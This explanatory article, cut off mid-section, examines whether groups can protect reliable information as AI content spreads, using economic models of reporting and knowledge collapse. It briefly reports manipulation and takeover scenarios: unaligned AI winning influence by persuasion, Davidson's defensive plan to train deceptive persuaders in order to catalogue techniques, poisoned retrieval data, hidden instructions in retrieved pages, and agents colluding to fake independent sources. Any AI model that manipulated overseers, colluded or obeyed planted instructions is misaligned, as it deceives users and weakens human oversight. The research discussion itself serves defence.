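# Can a group protect its own access to reliable information when AI-generated content fills the shared information environment?

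## What can be bought privately and what is shared

People get most of their beliefs about medicine, politics or events in other countries secondhand, from newspapers, textbooks, encyclopaedias, colleagues and, increasingly, AI systems trained on text from all these sources. A society's shared epistemic (knowledge-related) environment consists of such sources and the channels, institutions and habits of trust through which its people come to know things. Nearly everyone contributes to this environment, but no one owns it.

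AI has made it very easy to add to the shared information environment. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can write an article, a product review or a plausible scientific paper in minutes. Synthetic content is the usual name for text, images, audio or video that comes wholly or mainly from an AI system. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles. Much synthetic content is accurate and useful, but some is wrong and some is made to deceive.

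Companies also sell AI as protection. A private filter is a tool or service that screens what one person or group sees without changing anyone else's information environment. An AI advisor is an AI system that a person asks for answers or recommendations instead of reading the sources. A group with money can buy both. It may then have secured its own access to reliable information, or it may still rely on the environment it shares with everyone else. Which is true depends first on an old question in economics about which goods a seller can reserve for the people who pay.

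### Rival, excludable and shared goods

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if it is practical to keep people who have not paid from using it. Combining these properties gives four kinds of good, and each kind includes some information.

| | Non-payers can be kept out | Non-payers cannot practicably be kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: an hour of a lawyer's time | Common-pool resource: the public's attention |
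| Non-rival | Club good: a paid newsletter | Public good: a published fact |

A newsletter can take on a thousand new subscribers without taking anything from the old ones, and its publisher can shut out everyone else. But the publisher has no practicable way to stop the facts in it from spreading. Once the newsletter reports that a bank is insolvent, a subscriber can tell a friend and a competitor can restate the news in its own words. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, a primer for scientists and engineers, says that information is non-excludable because preventing someone from using it is expensive. When that cost changes, the line between what can be bought privately and what is shared moves. Copyright, licences and paywalls have shifted it before. Scholars have called the twentieth-century growth of intellectual property a "second enclosure movement",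 after the fencing of English common land between about 1600 and 1800.

Attention is easier to protect for one reader than for the public. Noual (2023) observes in *A Knowledge Producer's View on the Knowledge Commons* that someone busy with category theory can't learn about AI at the same time, so pieces of knowledge compete for readers even though knowledge itself never runs out. Noual quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and recalls the French television executive who said in 2004 that his channel sold Coca-Cola "available brain time". With a phone in every pocket, nobody can easily keep content producers away from the public's attention. A private filter lets one reader keep them out, but it leaves everyone else's attention exposed.

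A commons is a resource that people share and no one privately owns. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that such resources are doomed, because each user gains by taking more until nothing is left. Williams calls this an oversimplification at best and contrasts it with the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied commons that lasted. Roughly, their users controlled who had access and governed themselves.

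Knowledge also needs this kind of care. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drawing on Charlotte Hess and Ostrom, argues that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but the labour of curating, hosting and documenting it, and of tracking where its contents came from, is scarce. Every shared body of knowledge has people who decide what gets in, such as peer reviewers, Wikipedia editors and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. According to Williams, easily produced AI-written submissions are now overwhelming nearly all of them.

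The burden on those volunteers is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Someone saves a week by having a machine write a paper, and an unpaid reviewer spends an afternoon reading it. Other externalities are harder to notice. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) describes learning as a public good that people produce as a by-product of effort they make for themselves, so a tool that saves the effort also removes the learning. This mechanism is central to recent formal models.

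### Four things a group may want to protect

"Access to reliable information" runs together several goods on which payment works differently. The division that follows is this reference's own. A group may want to protect:

- the answers its members receive when they ask something;
- the public knowledge behind those answers, such as research literature, news reporting and official statistics;
- the beliefs of other people whose choices affect the group;
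- common knowledge of what is true, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Suppose an association of family doctors buys its members an AI advisor that is up to date, well tested and free of advertising.

The answers are a club good because a login keeps out doctors who have not paid their dues, and one member's question about a drug interaction takes only a little computing time from the others. Patients and colleagues elsewhere also benefit when members pass on what they learn, which does the members no harm. The gains can be large. Marchal and colleagues imagine an agent that helps a layperson consulting an attorney, a physician or a broker by translating the jargon, checking the advice for conflicts of interest and suggesting questions to ask. The doctors would get similar help when they meet a drug company's sales representative.

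Public knowledge is harder to secure privately. The advisor draws on trials, case reports and reviews that come mostly from people outside the association. The association can license a library of existing papers, have its staff remove the bad ones, and keep it behind the same login, but it cannot so easily buy next year's research. Williams relies on the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who argued in 2002 that some information goods need many small contributions of varied expertise, and that loosely organised groups produce these goods more efficiently than firms or markets do. Benkler's "most important" example was science. If he is right, a private substitute for the medical literature would be poor value for any association.

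The doctors could instead pay to keep the public literature clean, for example by hiring people to find and report fabricated trials. Those people would have plenty to do, since Williams cites a count of more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025. The spending could help, but it would benefit every doctor in the world, including those who pay no dues, so each possible contributor has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

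The advisor requires a login, but it also depends on writing that many people contributed to a shared pool. Williams cites Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel (2025), who estimated that training text would be the largest cost of a major AI model if developers had to pay for the work of writing it. The association is largely paying for restricted access to material drawn from that pool. Williams thinks enclosing shared writing in this way amounts to theft, though the article also acknowledges that AI gives something back, including new mathematics.

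A group that buys access to reliable information is still affected by what other people believe. A doctor with perfect advice still treats measles in families who refused the vaccine, and works under rules that depend on what legislators believe. A public information campaign might reduce measles cases, but doctors who gave nothing to it would benefit just as much. The stakes are higher with misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. *Project ideas* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, attributes most of the existential risk from such AI to future people underestimating a danger that turns out to be real. A group that had judged the danger correctly would suffer from that mistake as much as anyone.

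Common knowledge depends on people knowing what others know, so no one can have it alone. The association can create some among its members if they all get the same answer and know that the others do too. They then share a standard when they refer patients to each other. But doctors can't have common knowledge with their patients unless the patients have it too.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

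One argument from AI safety suggests that groups can maintain their position whatever kind of good is at stake. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set it out in 2019 in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*. Suppose that humans control 99% of the world's resources, an unaligned AI controls the other 1%, and the human share is divided equally among 99 groups. Each group then has the same resources as the AI. If every group can also acquire influence as effectively as the AI can, each of the 100 players should expect to end up with about 1/100 of the total influence. Humans would together keep about 99%, in proportion to their resources.

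The step about effectiveness is the assumption that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of influence. Christiano means flexible influence, which people can save and use once they have worked out what they want.

The name "strategy stealing" comes from a game theory proof that the second player in certain symmetric games cannot have a guaranteed win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then follow the same strategy. In Christiano's argument, a group only needs its own AI that looks for good strategies as well as the opponent does, so it doesn't have to spy on the opponent. The symmetry step goes back to Jessica Taylor's work on games in which the players' shares always add up to one. Her theorems hold under narrow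 conditions, and when applied to the real world they are closer to an intuition than a proof.

The idea is attractive when applied to information. If somebody uses AI to flood the family doctors with content or to persuade them, the doctors' association can use equally strong AI to filter, check and argue back. But Christiano also listed ways the assumption might fail, and two of these concern persuasion.

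An opponent who cannot take a group's money may be able to change its members' values instead, by persuading them to want something else. The group then keeps its resources but spends them on the opponent's ends. If the opponent is an AI whose goals no conversation will change, the group cannot use persuasion in return.

The other exception is that some views spread more easily than others, so two groups with equal budgets and equally good AI can win different numbers of converts. Doctors have reason to worry about this, because their honest message is often that a treatment helps some patients a little, which is harder to spread than the promise of a miracle cure.

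People could shield their values by isolating themselves, but Christiano remarks that they may not want to pay for this defence. Besides the expense, isolation can keep out useful corrections. A doctor who reads only what her own filter has approved, for example, may miss the argument that would have corrected her.

He also points out that a majority can stop a minority instead of matching its every move. Those who hold 99% of the resources can forbid a method of persuasion or shut down whoever uses it. This is a real advantage, but it does not let each group protect itself alone, as the symmetric argument seemed to. The 99 groups must cooperate to stop the minority, and the protection is a public good because a group that contributed nothing is just as safe afterwards.

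Christiano judged the assumption mostly true, but some readers thought it mostly false after reading his list of exceptions. In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the assumption's failure as a deeper threat than conflicts that leave all sides poorer.

Conflicts that leave all sides poorer are still a serious problem for a group that wants reliable information, though, because the assumption is only about shares of influence. If every group's knowledge decays at the same rate, their shares stay the same, but every group's doctors are worse informed. Forethought's *Project ideas* adds that groups might not lose influence when their knowledge decays. Until now, they have partly depended on accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. Once they can hand all decisions to capable AI, their own beliefs could become much less accurate without any loss of power.

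### Hardened defences, or no way out

Some writers think AI can strengthen each person's or group's defences against unreliable information. Others think a group cannot escape the effects of living in a poorly informed society. Nearly all of them qualify their view.

*Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (Davidson, 2023) gives a detailed proposal for helping people resist manipulation. Developers would train one AI to persuade people of both true and false statements. Another AI would study the conversations, identify the techniques that work as well for falsehoods as for truths, and describe each one clearly enough for a person to check whether a text uses it. Narrow detector programs would learn to flag these techniques. The first AI would then try to persuade people who have the detectors, which would reveal new techniques, and the cycle would repeat. A detector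 might eventually warn its user that, in similar conversations, deceptive AIs use a certain form of argument three times as often as truthful ones.

Davidson links the plan to strategy-stealing. He thinks its benefit might be fairly large, but it might also be small because the worst manipulation may be too complicated or too dependent on context to catch. His main concern is protecting the people who oversee AI systems, so that they do not reward a system for fooling them. This differs from the doctors' association's situation.

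A commenter on Davidson's post objected that a catalogue of techniques that reliably deceive people would be just as useful to criminals, advertisers and autocrats, and would remain dangerous until everyone had the training or software to resist them. Research that protects one group would therefore expose people who are slower to buy protection to more deception.

Forethought's *Project ideas* expects people to let AI assistants select and filter what they see, and says that this "could be crucial for defending against persuasion attempts from outsiders". It also warns that some people will ask for protection from views that they now find reprehensible but that may be correct, and will then never change their minds. Some communities, it adds, will press their members to filter in this way, whether or not they admit why. An association that picks one AI advisor for all its members gains a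 little of this control over what they see, even if it never means to use it.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that, as AI takes over research and development, anyone willing to devote enough computing power will be able to quickly build strong tools for working out what is true. The hard part would then be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure that the tools do track the truth, so shared goods would still matter. According to *Project ideas*, a buyer with its own AI developers can verify some of a supplier's claims by rerunning the key experiments, while a buyer without technical knowledge has to rely on track records and endorsements from people or institutions it trusts. Family doctors are the second kind of buyer. Their association could commission a private evaluation, but a published record of which advisors are truthful serves every buyer once it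 exists.

Not all work on "AI for epistemics", the use of AI to help people reach accurate beliefs, supports private defence. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) is about society-wide processes. Its proposals include independent evaluators who publish reports on how truthful AI systems are, and possibly laws against AI systems that systematically tell different audiences contradictory things. It also proposes getting the strongest tools to AI companies, governments and opposition parties at about the same time, so that they can check one another. The work is urgent partly because bad judgement can reinforce itself, since people who start from a poor enough position cannot tell which methods are truth-seeking.

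The philosopher Neil Levy (2025) defends a collective approach he calls epistemic environmentalism. He argues that the best way to improve how people form beliefs is to improve their environment, rather than to teach critical thinking or cultivate intellectual virtues. His argument rests on the account of reasoning in his book *Bad Beliefs*. In a reply to critics, he writes that "good thinking is distributed across agents". In his view, people rationally take most things on trust from those around them, usually without noticing, so sensible people in a polluted environment end up with false beliefs. A milder version of the thesis allows for help aimed at individuals but holds that improving the environment would probably achieve more.

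Levy writes about human belief in general. His claim is about where effort does the most good, which is weaker than the claim that no group can protect itself. Someone who thinks private defence works could accept everything he says about unaided readers and reply that the doctors now have help with their reading.

Marchal and colleagues show why that reply may not be enough. They suggest that an AI agent could be an "epistemic backstop" for its user, flagging fallacies and factual errors as they come up. But the quality of its output depends heavily on the quality of its inputs, and attackers can plant misleading data in the collections it searches or hide instructions in the pages it retrieves. False information can also spread without an attacker. In one of their scenarios, an agent writing a report about market sentiment picks up a fictional story about a company's coming collapse and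 reports it as news, and other AI systems take it in and spread it. Agents could also collude to produce content that appears to come from many independent sources, so an advisor that checks sources against each other would find that they agree. The paper presents these as possibilities and does not estimate how common they are or will be.

A buyer of protection also depends on the supplier. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over. He argued that defensive technology would make such a takeover much harder, including one that worked through persuasion. A critique, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, objects that in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so the defences would have to come from those AIs, which might produce poor ones or none. This objection is much weaker where several independent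 developers compete, and the critic accepts that Buterin's picture could make sense in such a world.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Nothing in Davidson's or Forethought's proposals would let one group pay to make everyone else's beliefs accurate and keep the benefit to itself, and an environmentalist can agree that a good advisor is better than a bad one. They disagree about how long an advisor's answers can stay good while the public knowledge behind them gets worse. With a clean archive, the doctors' advisor might do well for years on drugs whose effects were settled decades ago, but for a drug approved last month it can rely only on what the outside world has just published.

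## Models of who pays for true reporting

A published fact is a public good, but someone first has to pay for the clinical trial, the reporter at the council meeting or the search through a company's accounts. Economists studied an earlier form of this problem in financial markets decades before AI-generated content appeared.

### The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox

When a trader learns that a company is doing well and buys its shares, the price rises, and anyone watching the price can infer the good news for free. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices can't fully reveal information that is costly to gather. If they did, traders who paid for research would do no better than traders who only watched the price, so nobody would pay. Prices would then reveal nothing, which couldn't last either,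 because the first trader to do some research would profit from it.

Grossman and Stiglitz's solution depends on noise. In their model, traders can pay a fixed cost to observe part of a risky asset's future return. The asset's supply also varies at random, so a trader who sees only a high price can't tell whether informed traders are buying or little of the asset is for sale. This confusion lets informed traders keep part of their advantage. Traders go on buying information until it is worth only what it costs, which leaves prices partly informative. More noise leads more traders to buy information, just enough to keep prices as informative as before. Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove their conjectures in general, but they confirmed them in an example they could solve exactly.

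The same difficulty arises wherever one person pays to learn something and others can use the result without paying. Whoever does the work has to keep part of its value or get paid in some other way. In financial markets, random noise in prices happens to hide some of what informed traders know, which lets them profit from it. Newspapers relied on advertising.

### A market for truth and lies

Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that he and a graduate student had extended the 1980 argument to AI. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) set out the model in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*. They start from the old arrangement in which good reporting attracted readers and readers attracted advertisers. They call this a "peculiar, but workable, solution" to paying for a public good. Search engines and social media weakened the arrangement by taking readers' attention.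 An AI advisor can weaken it further by using reporters' findings to answer questions without sending anyone to the newspaper.

Society in the model has a stock of true information and a stock of false information. Both grow when producers publish, and both lose a fixed fraction each period because news goes out of date. The producers include newspapers, broadcasters, specialist journals and websites. All start identical, and each is too small to affect the whole.

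A share ω (omega) of readers have a free and perfect private filter, so they recognize and ignore every lie. The others can't tell lies from truth. Readers spend more time on news when more of it looks true to them, but each addition attracts less extra time than the one before. A reader with a filter spends time in proportion to the flow of true content raised to the power σ (sigma), a number between 0 and 1. For a reader without a filter, the same formula applies to true and false content together. Readers divide their time among producers according to how much each one publishes.

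Consumers pay nothing. Advertisers pay producers for the time consumers spend on the producers' work, but intermediaries such as search engines and AI advisors take a share λ of all the time consumers spend looking for information. Producers earn only on the remaining 1 − λ.

A lie costs a fraction θ (theta) of what a true report costs, because it requires no investigation. Each additional lie or true report costs more than the last, at a rate set by a parameter ε (epsilon) greater than 1.

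Suppose that readers with and without filters value news equally, and that all current reporting is true. The first lie would attract only the unfiltered readers, so it would earn 1 − ω times as much as a true report, and it would cost θ times as much to produce. The lie is profitable only if 1 − ω is larger than θ, so when ω + θ is at least 1, all reporting stays true. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call this the truthful equilibrium.

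When ω + θ is below 1, truth and lies coexist. As lies spread, true reports become scarce, and readers with filters give all their time to the few that remain. This raises the income from each true report until true reporting is as profitable as lying. The paper also treats the share of lies as a measure of polarisation, since people with and without filters see increasingly different news as that share grows.

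In a simplified case, the false share of new content has an exact formula:

P = 1 − [(ω/(1−ω)) × (θ/(1−θ))]^(1/(1−σ))

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet simplify their model by assuming that all readers value information equally, and that the value and cost of information don't depend on how many old lies have accumulated. They do this mainly to make the model solvable, but add that the simplification would fit a world in which people soon recognize old lies as false.

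### A worked example

This example assumes that a lie costs a fifth as much as a true report (θ = 0.2) and uses σ = 0.5 and ε = 1.5, as in the paper's graphs. None of these numbers comes from data, so the results illustrate the mechanism but do not measure its strength in reality.

With σ = 0.5, the exponent in the formula is 2, and θ/(1−θ) is 0.25. If half of readers have a filter, ω/(1−ω) is 1, and P is 1 − 0.25², or about 0.94. If 70% have one, P is about 0.66. If 80% have one, ω + θ reaches 1 and P is zero.

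The flow of true reporting takes one more step. As a fraction of what producers would publish in a world without lies, with the value and cost of information held fixed, it equals

(1−P) × [ω(1−P)^(σ−1) + 1 − ω] / [1 − P(1−θ)]^(ε−1)

because ε − σ is exactly 1 here. For ω = 0.5 this comes to 0.0625 × 2.5 / 0.5, or about 31%.

| Readers with a perfect filter (ω) | False share of new content (P) | True reporting, against a world without lies | All new content, against a world without lies |
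|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 31% | 5.0 times |
| 70% | 66% | 74% | 2.2 times |
| 80% | 0% | 100% | 1.0 times |

At 50%, someone with a perfect filter never believes a lie, but more than two thirds of the true reporting has disappeared. The filter can throw out fifteen of every sixteen items, but it can't replace the articles that producers never wrote because lies paid better. The advisor to the family doctors' association would reject every false report about a new drug, but would have less than a third of the true ones left to work with. The association would have protected its members' answers against deception, but not the public knowledge behind them.

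A filter also helps people who don't have one, because each new filter takes a customer away from the producers of lies. When the share of readers with filters rises from 70% to 80%, lies disappear for everyone, including the 20% without one. Vaccination works in a similar way, since an infection can die out before everyone is immune. The coverage needed to eliminate lies is 1 − θ, where θ is the relative cost of lies, so it rises as lies get cheaper. If 80% of readers have perfect filters and AI halves θ from 0.2 to 0.1, the false share of new content jumps from zero to 80%, and true reporting falls by a quarter. Eliminating lies again would require 90% of readers to have filters.

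### Path dependence and information collapse

So far the value and cost of information have been fixed, but in the full model both depend on how much true information society already has. When society has very little, new facts are expensive to find because reporters lack the background knowledge they need. When it has a great deal, one more fact adds little value and is harder to find because the easy discoveries have already been made. The ratio of value to cost is therefore low at both extremes and highest somewhere between them.

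This shape produces a tipping point. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's illustrative curve, which assumes no lies and intermediaries taking 20% of attention, the stock of true information settles at about 6.2 in arbitrary units if it starts above about 1.5. If it starts lower, producers can't replace information as fast as it goes out of date, and the stock falls to zero. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call this an information collapse. A temporary shock, such as a few years in which many newspapers close, can have permanent effects if it pushes the stock below the tipping point, because restoring the old conditions would not bring the information back.

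Lies make a collapse easier. Adding the 70% case from the table to the same curve lowers the resting level from 6.2 to about 4.9 and raises the tipping point from 1.5 to about 2.1, so a smaller shock is enough to cause a collapse. In the 50% case there is no resting level above zero, and the stock runs down wherever it starts. This happens whenever fewer than about 65% of readers have filters, and then even readers with perfect filters end up with no true information.

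Intermediaries can cause a collapse without any lies. Raising their share of attention from 20% to 40% lowers the resting level from 6.2 to about 5.0, and that level disappears once their share exceeds about half. These figures come from an illustrative curve, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose to study the case in which zero is a stable resting point. They show how a collapse could happen but do not estimate how close one is. The model also fits fast-changing subjects best, since settled knowledge goes out of date slowly.

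AI also helps by making existing information easier to find and use. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet compare the stock of information to a pie. A better AI immediately gives each person a larger share, and people praise the technology. If it also reduces the reward for uncovering new information, the pie slowly shrinks, and people may end up better or worse informed than before. Users' early satisfaction with an AI advisor is therefore little evidence of its long-run effect.

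A more accurate AI advisor can do more harm to reporting. While AI systems make mistakes, people have a reason to check the original sources, and their visits earn those sources money, but that reason weakens as the systems improve. In a newspaper article, *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge*, Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet (2026) write that AI only has to be good enough to destroy the incentives for human reporting. It can do this before it can do the reporting itself.

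In Ethosfera's interview *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, Ventura-Bolet says that checking will always be harder than misinforming unless each person has an unbiased "me" agent that reads everything along with them. If everyone had such an agent, ω would be close to 1 and lying would stop being profitable. But if people let their agents read for them, advertisers would have nobody to reach, so this private defence would still leave true reporting without its income.

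Chan (2026) reaches a similar result in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, using a model in which content is truthful, AI answers are accurate and users are rational. An AI platform that gives too little weight to the future supply of content sends too few visitors to its sources, and the open web can no longer sustain itself. Visits also help search engines identify good sources, so conventional search gets worse as visits fall, and this pushes still more people towards AI.

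### When checking costs money

The filter in the Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model is free. In a published commentary, *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"*, Li (2025) suggests letting people choose whether to pay for verification. The 1980 paradox would then return in a new form. If so many people paid for filters that lies disappeared, filters would no longer benefit their owners. Some people would stop paying, and lies would become profitable again. As long as people buy filters only for their own protection and every filter costs something, private purchases can reduce lies but can't eliminate them.

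*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, by Zhang and Zhang (2025), builds the cost of checking content into its model. A platform such as a social network first decides how strictly to moderate content and which kinds to promote. Producers then choose whether to make high-quality or low-quality content. Readers then see an unreliable sign of each item's quality and decide whether to pay to find out its true quality. The cost of checking varies from reader to reader.

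In Zhang and Zhang's model, AI affects producers' costs. They assume that it can replace skilled people in making low-quality content but only assist them in making high-quality content. Under their simulation's settings, a 1% fall in the price of AI lowers the cost of low-quality content by about 0.9% and that of high-quality content by about 0.3%. Cheaper AI therefore shifts the balance towards low-quality content, even though it lowers costs for both kinds of producer.

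Verification is a public good because when more readers check, the signs of quality that everyone sees become more accurate, which also helps readers who don't check. Each reader weighs the effort of checking against only their own gain, so readers check less than would be best for them as a group. Zhang and Zhang add two further failures: producers ignore the harm that bad content does, and a platform may earn more by promoting it.

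Zhang and Zhang's theorem that verification is under-supplied follows directly from their assumption that checking helps other people, so it is only as strong as that assumption. They also claim that the equilibrium is unique, but they prove only that at least one exists. In their simulation of 100 producers and 300 consumers, a subsidy that made checking cheaper cut the share of attention going to low-quality content from 77% to 61%. Overall welfare rose by only 1.6%, and trust fell. Cheaper AI came with much more low-quality content, but its correlation with lower welfare was weak, at about 0.17. Zhang and Zhang chose the simulation's settings instead of estimating them, so these figures don't show how large the problem is outside the simulation.

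People don't necessarily check less when others are checking too. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, a 2026 network model, each person gains more from verification when their neighbours also do it, so well-connected people encourage one another. Verification here includes fact-checking, avoiding poor content and moderating a local forum. A close-knit group such as the doctors' association might therefore maintain a standard of checking that scattered individuals would not. The model also assumes that more AI content, or worse AI content, reduces everyone's effort, because checking takes longer when there is more to check.

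Whether people free-ride or encourage one another probably depends on what they are checking. Once someone has exposed a fabricated trial, nobody else needs to. But keeping a discussion forum clean takes several people at once, and one member's work is wasted if the others let everything through.

### How far the assumptions hold

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet leave out subscriptions, citing broad agreement about their limits. A newspaper with subscribers can lose visits to AI and still get paid, and a group can decide to fund it. According to the trade publication PPC Land, compared with Google, ChatGPT sends a larger share of its visitors to subscription-supported and non-profit sites and a smaller share to sites funded by advertising. This suggests that the problems their model predicts apply most to the advertising-funded publishers it describes.

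Producers who charge readers still compete with AI, however. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) models consumers who pay for information and choose at most one source, either a content producer or an AI that combines content from many producers, so a producer loses the whole sale when a reader picks the AI. Whether subscriptions help depends on how many people will pay for the original reporting, which can't be determined from a model.

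The model also leaves out reputation, so a producer caught lying today earns as much tomorrow as one that told the truth. The paper acknowledges that adding reputation might matter, and cites a field experiment by Filipe Campante and colleagues in which concern about AI-generated misinformation lowered trust in news overall but raised demand for the most trusted outlets. Li points out that reputation and legal liability both raise the effective cost of lying. In the worked example, a rise in θ from 0.2 to 0.3 would eliminate lies when 70% of readers have filters. Reputation does much less to restrain the owner of an anonymous website, who can open another one next week, than a newspaper publisher who hopes to be in business in ten years.

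The model's least supported assumption is about how AI affects ω, the share of people who can recognise lies. AI can help producers disguise false content and help readers detect it. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet "presume that the effect of AI on ω is likely negative", because AI is already helping to make convincing fakes while its help with detection is less clear, and because users don't verify everything they read. In the Ethosfera interview, Stiglitz says that the makers of deepfakes are currently ahead of the detectors. Neither statement is a measurement. If good filters became cheap and nearly universal, the same equations would predict fewer lies and more true reporting.

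A perfect filter is also unrealistic. Li would replace it with a probability of detection that falls as lies get more realistic, and notes that AI lets liars target the people most likely to believe them, including some who would normally see through a lie. A filter that works on average may then fail to catch the lies designed for its owner.

A rival model, in *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* (Krasowski, 2026), gives more weight to AI's help for honest producers. In this model, AI takes readers from websites but also lowers the cost of creating sites. If AI takes half of the readers, the number of creators holds steady only if AI also halves their costs. When the Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model excludes lies and uses the values of σ and ε above, it gives the same result: true reporting depends on whether costs fall as fast as income. Krasowski finds that weak AI lowers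 the average quality of what people consume, because it draws readers away without offering much in return. Strong enough AI can raise quality above what it would be without AI by combining many sources well.

Krasowski's optimism calls for caution because the model contains no deliberate lies and lowers costs equally for every creator. AI makes it much cheaper to write up an investigation, but it may save less on gaining a source's trust or waiting for a court to release documents. This is why Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect the largest savings in low-quality content.

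There is some evidence about λ, the share of attention that intermediaries take. *Answering Without Referring* (Shi, 2026) finds that wider access to AI search cuts conventional search use by 9.4%, and that informational websites lose the most search visitors. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that users ended their session after 26% of searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 16% of searches without one. Both findings fit a rise in λ, but neither measures the total share.

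It is less clear that lost attention has reduced reporting. In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied 30 newspaper publishers and found that their traffic fell by about 13% relative to large retail sites after August 2024. Most of the fall was in direct visits, so Google's AI summaries can't be the main explanation. Yet publishers' editorial job listings did not drop, and rose as a share of all their listings. Publishers also added advertising and targeting tools to their pages, which may have helped them earn more from each remaining visit. The model excludes that response because it assumes that revenue per minute of attention is fixed.

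The traffic data end in mid-2025, and newsrooms may take years to shrink after their income falls. Job listings also don't show how much investigation the new staff do. Still, the whole mechanism depends on fewer visits leading to less true reporting, and this early test did not detect that effect.

Li also distinguishes news from science. Advertising pays for much of the news, while grants, patents and journal subscriptions pay for much of research, so a clinical trial doesn't lose its funding when an AI advisor summarises the results. The difference could shrink if AI becomes the usual way to reach scientific knowledge and the people who produce it see their work used less and rewarded less. For now, the doctors' association has more reason to worry about the supply of reporting on a contaminated batch or a hospital's hidden death rate than about the supply of publicly funded drug trials.

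## A model of good personal advice that wears down shared knowledge

Shared knowledge can shrink even if nobody publishes a lie and no publisher depends on advertising, because people learn partly through effort that AI can save them. A doctor who lets an AI advisor identify a puzzling rash may help her patient just as well, but she has less to discuss with colleagues or write up.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), presents a mathematical model in which good personal advice wears down shared knowledge. It uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a long-run state in which shared general knowledge has vanished. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) instead connects the phrase with chatbots showing people a narrower range of knowledge than a web search does.

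### General knowledge and the case at hand

A good decision in the model needs both general knowledge that holds for everyone, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge about one case, such as a patient's symptoms and history. In each period a new cohort of people arrives, and each person estimates one general quantity and one quantity specific to their own case. An estimate succeeds if it is within one unit of the true value.

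The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. X is the precision of general knowledge, and Y is the precision of what a person knows about their own case. An estimate with precision x succeeds with probability G(x) = 2Φ(√x) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of success is 68% at a precision of 1 and 95% at a precision of 4.

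Someone who puts in effort e can expect a payoff of

U = v·G(X) + w·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α

Here v is the value of getting only the general estimate right, w is the extra value of getting both right, and v + w = 1. Knowledge of the case has no value by itself, because Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar assume that a doctor who has noted every symptom but doesn't understand the disease can't treat it. The last term is the burden of effort. Since α is greater than 1, each additional unit of effort adds more to that burden than the one before.

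The precision of a person's knowledge of their own case is

Y = Y₀ + c·e + τ

where Y₀ is what they know without trying, c is how much a unit of effort teaches them, and τ (tau) is the precision of the AI's advice. More precise advice makes effort less worthwhile, because someone who already knows a lot about their case gains little from learning more. General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, because G(X) multiplies G(Y) in the payoff.

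People choose the effort at which

w·G(X)·c·g(Y) = e^(α−1)

where g is the slope of G. The left side is what a little more effort adds to their own decision, and the right side is what it costs them. Nothing in this condition rewards them for adding to general knowledge, because each person's contribution is too small to affect it.

### How the stock rises and falls

Everyone's effort also produces a faint public signal about the general quantity. If E is a community's total effort and λ is how much each unit reveals, general knowledge follows the recursion

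1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE(t)) + Σ²

The cohort's discoveries add λE to the precision it inherited. The world then changes, as new diseases and treatments appear, which adds Σ² to the variance. Even a community that learned everything today could start the next period with a precision of at most 1/Σ².

If Σ² = 0.1 and effort stays constant, the stock of knowledge settles at the level where new learning exactly replaces what goes out of date.

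| Effort term λE | Steady stock X | Chance of a correct general estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 94% |
| 1 | 2.70 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 75% |

If λE drops from 2 to 0.2, the stock falls gradually, from 3.58 to 2.74 after one period, 2.27 after two and 1.98 after three, and approaches 1.32. A tenfold cut in effort therefore removes only about 63% of the stock, which would not collapse if effort stayed at the new level.

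### When lower effort feeds on itself

In the full model, people put in less effort when there is less general knowledge to build on. Whether that knowledge collapses depends on how the effort they choose compares with the effort needed to maintain it.

Keeping the stock at X requires λE = Σ²X²/(1 − Σ²X). When X is small, this is close to Σ²X², so halving the stock cuts the required effort to about a quarter. It also lowers the reward for effort by about 29%, because G(X) is roughly proportional to the square root of X when X is small. If α is 1.5, people respond by halving their effort, which is still more than the smaller stock requires, so knowledge recovers. If α is 1.2, they cut their effort to about 18% of its old level, below the required 25%, so the stock falls further.

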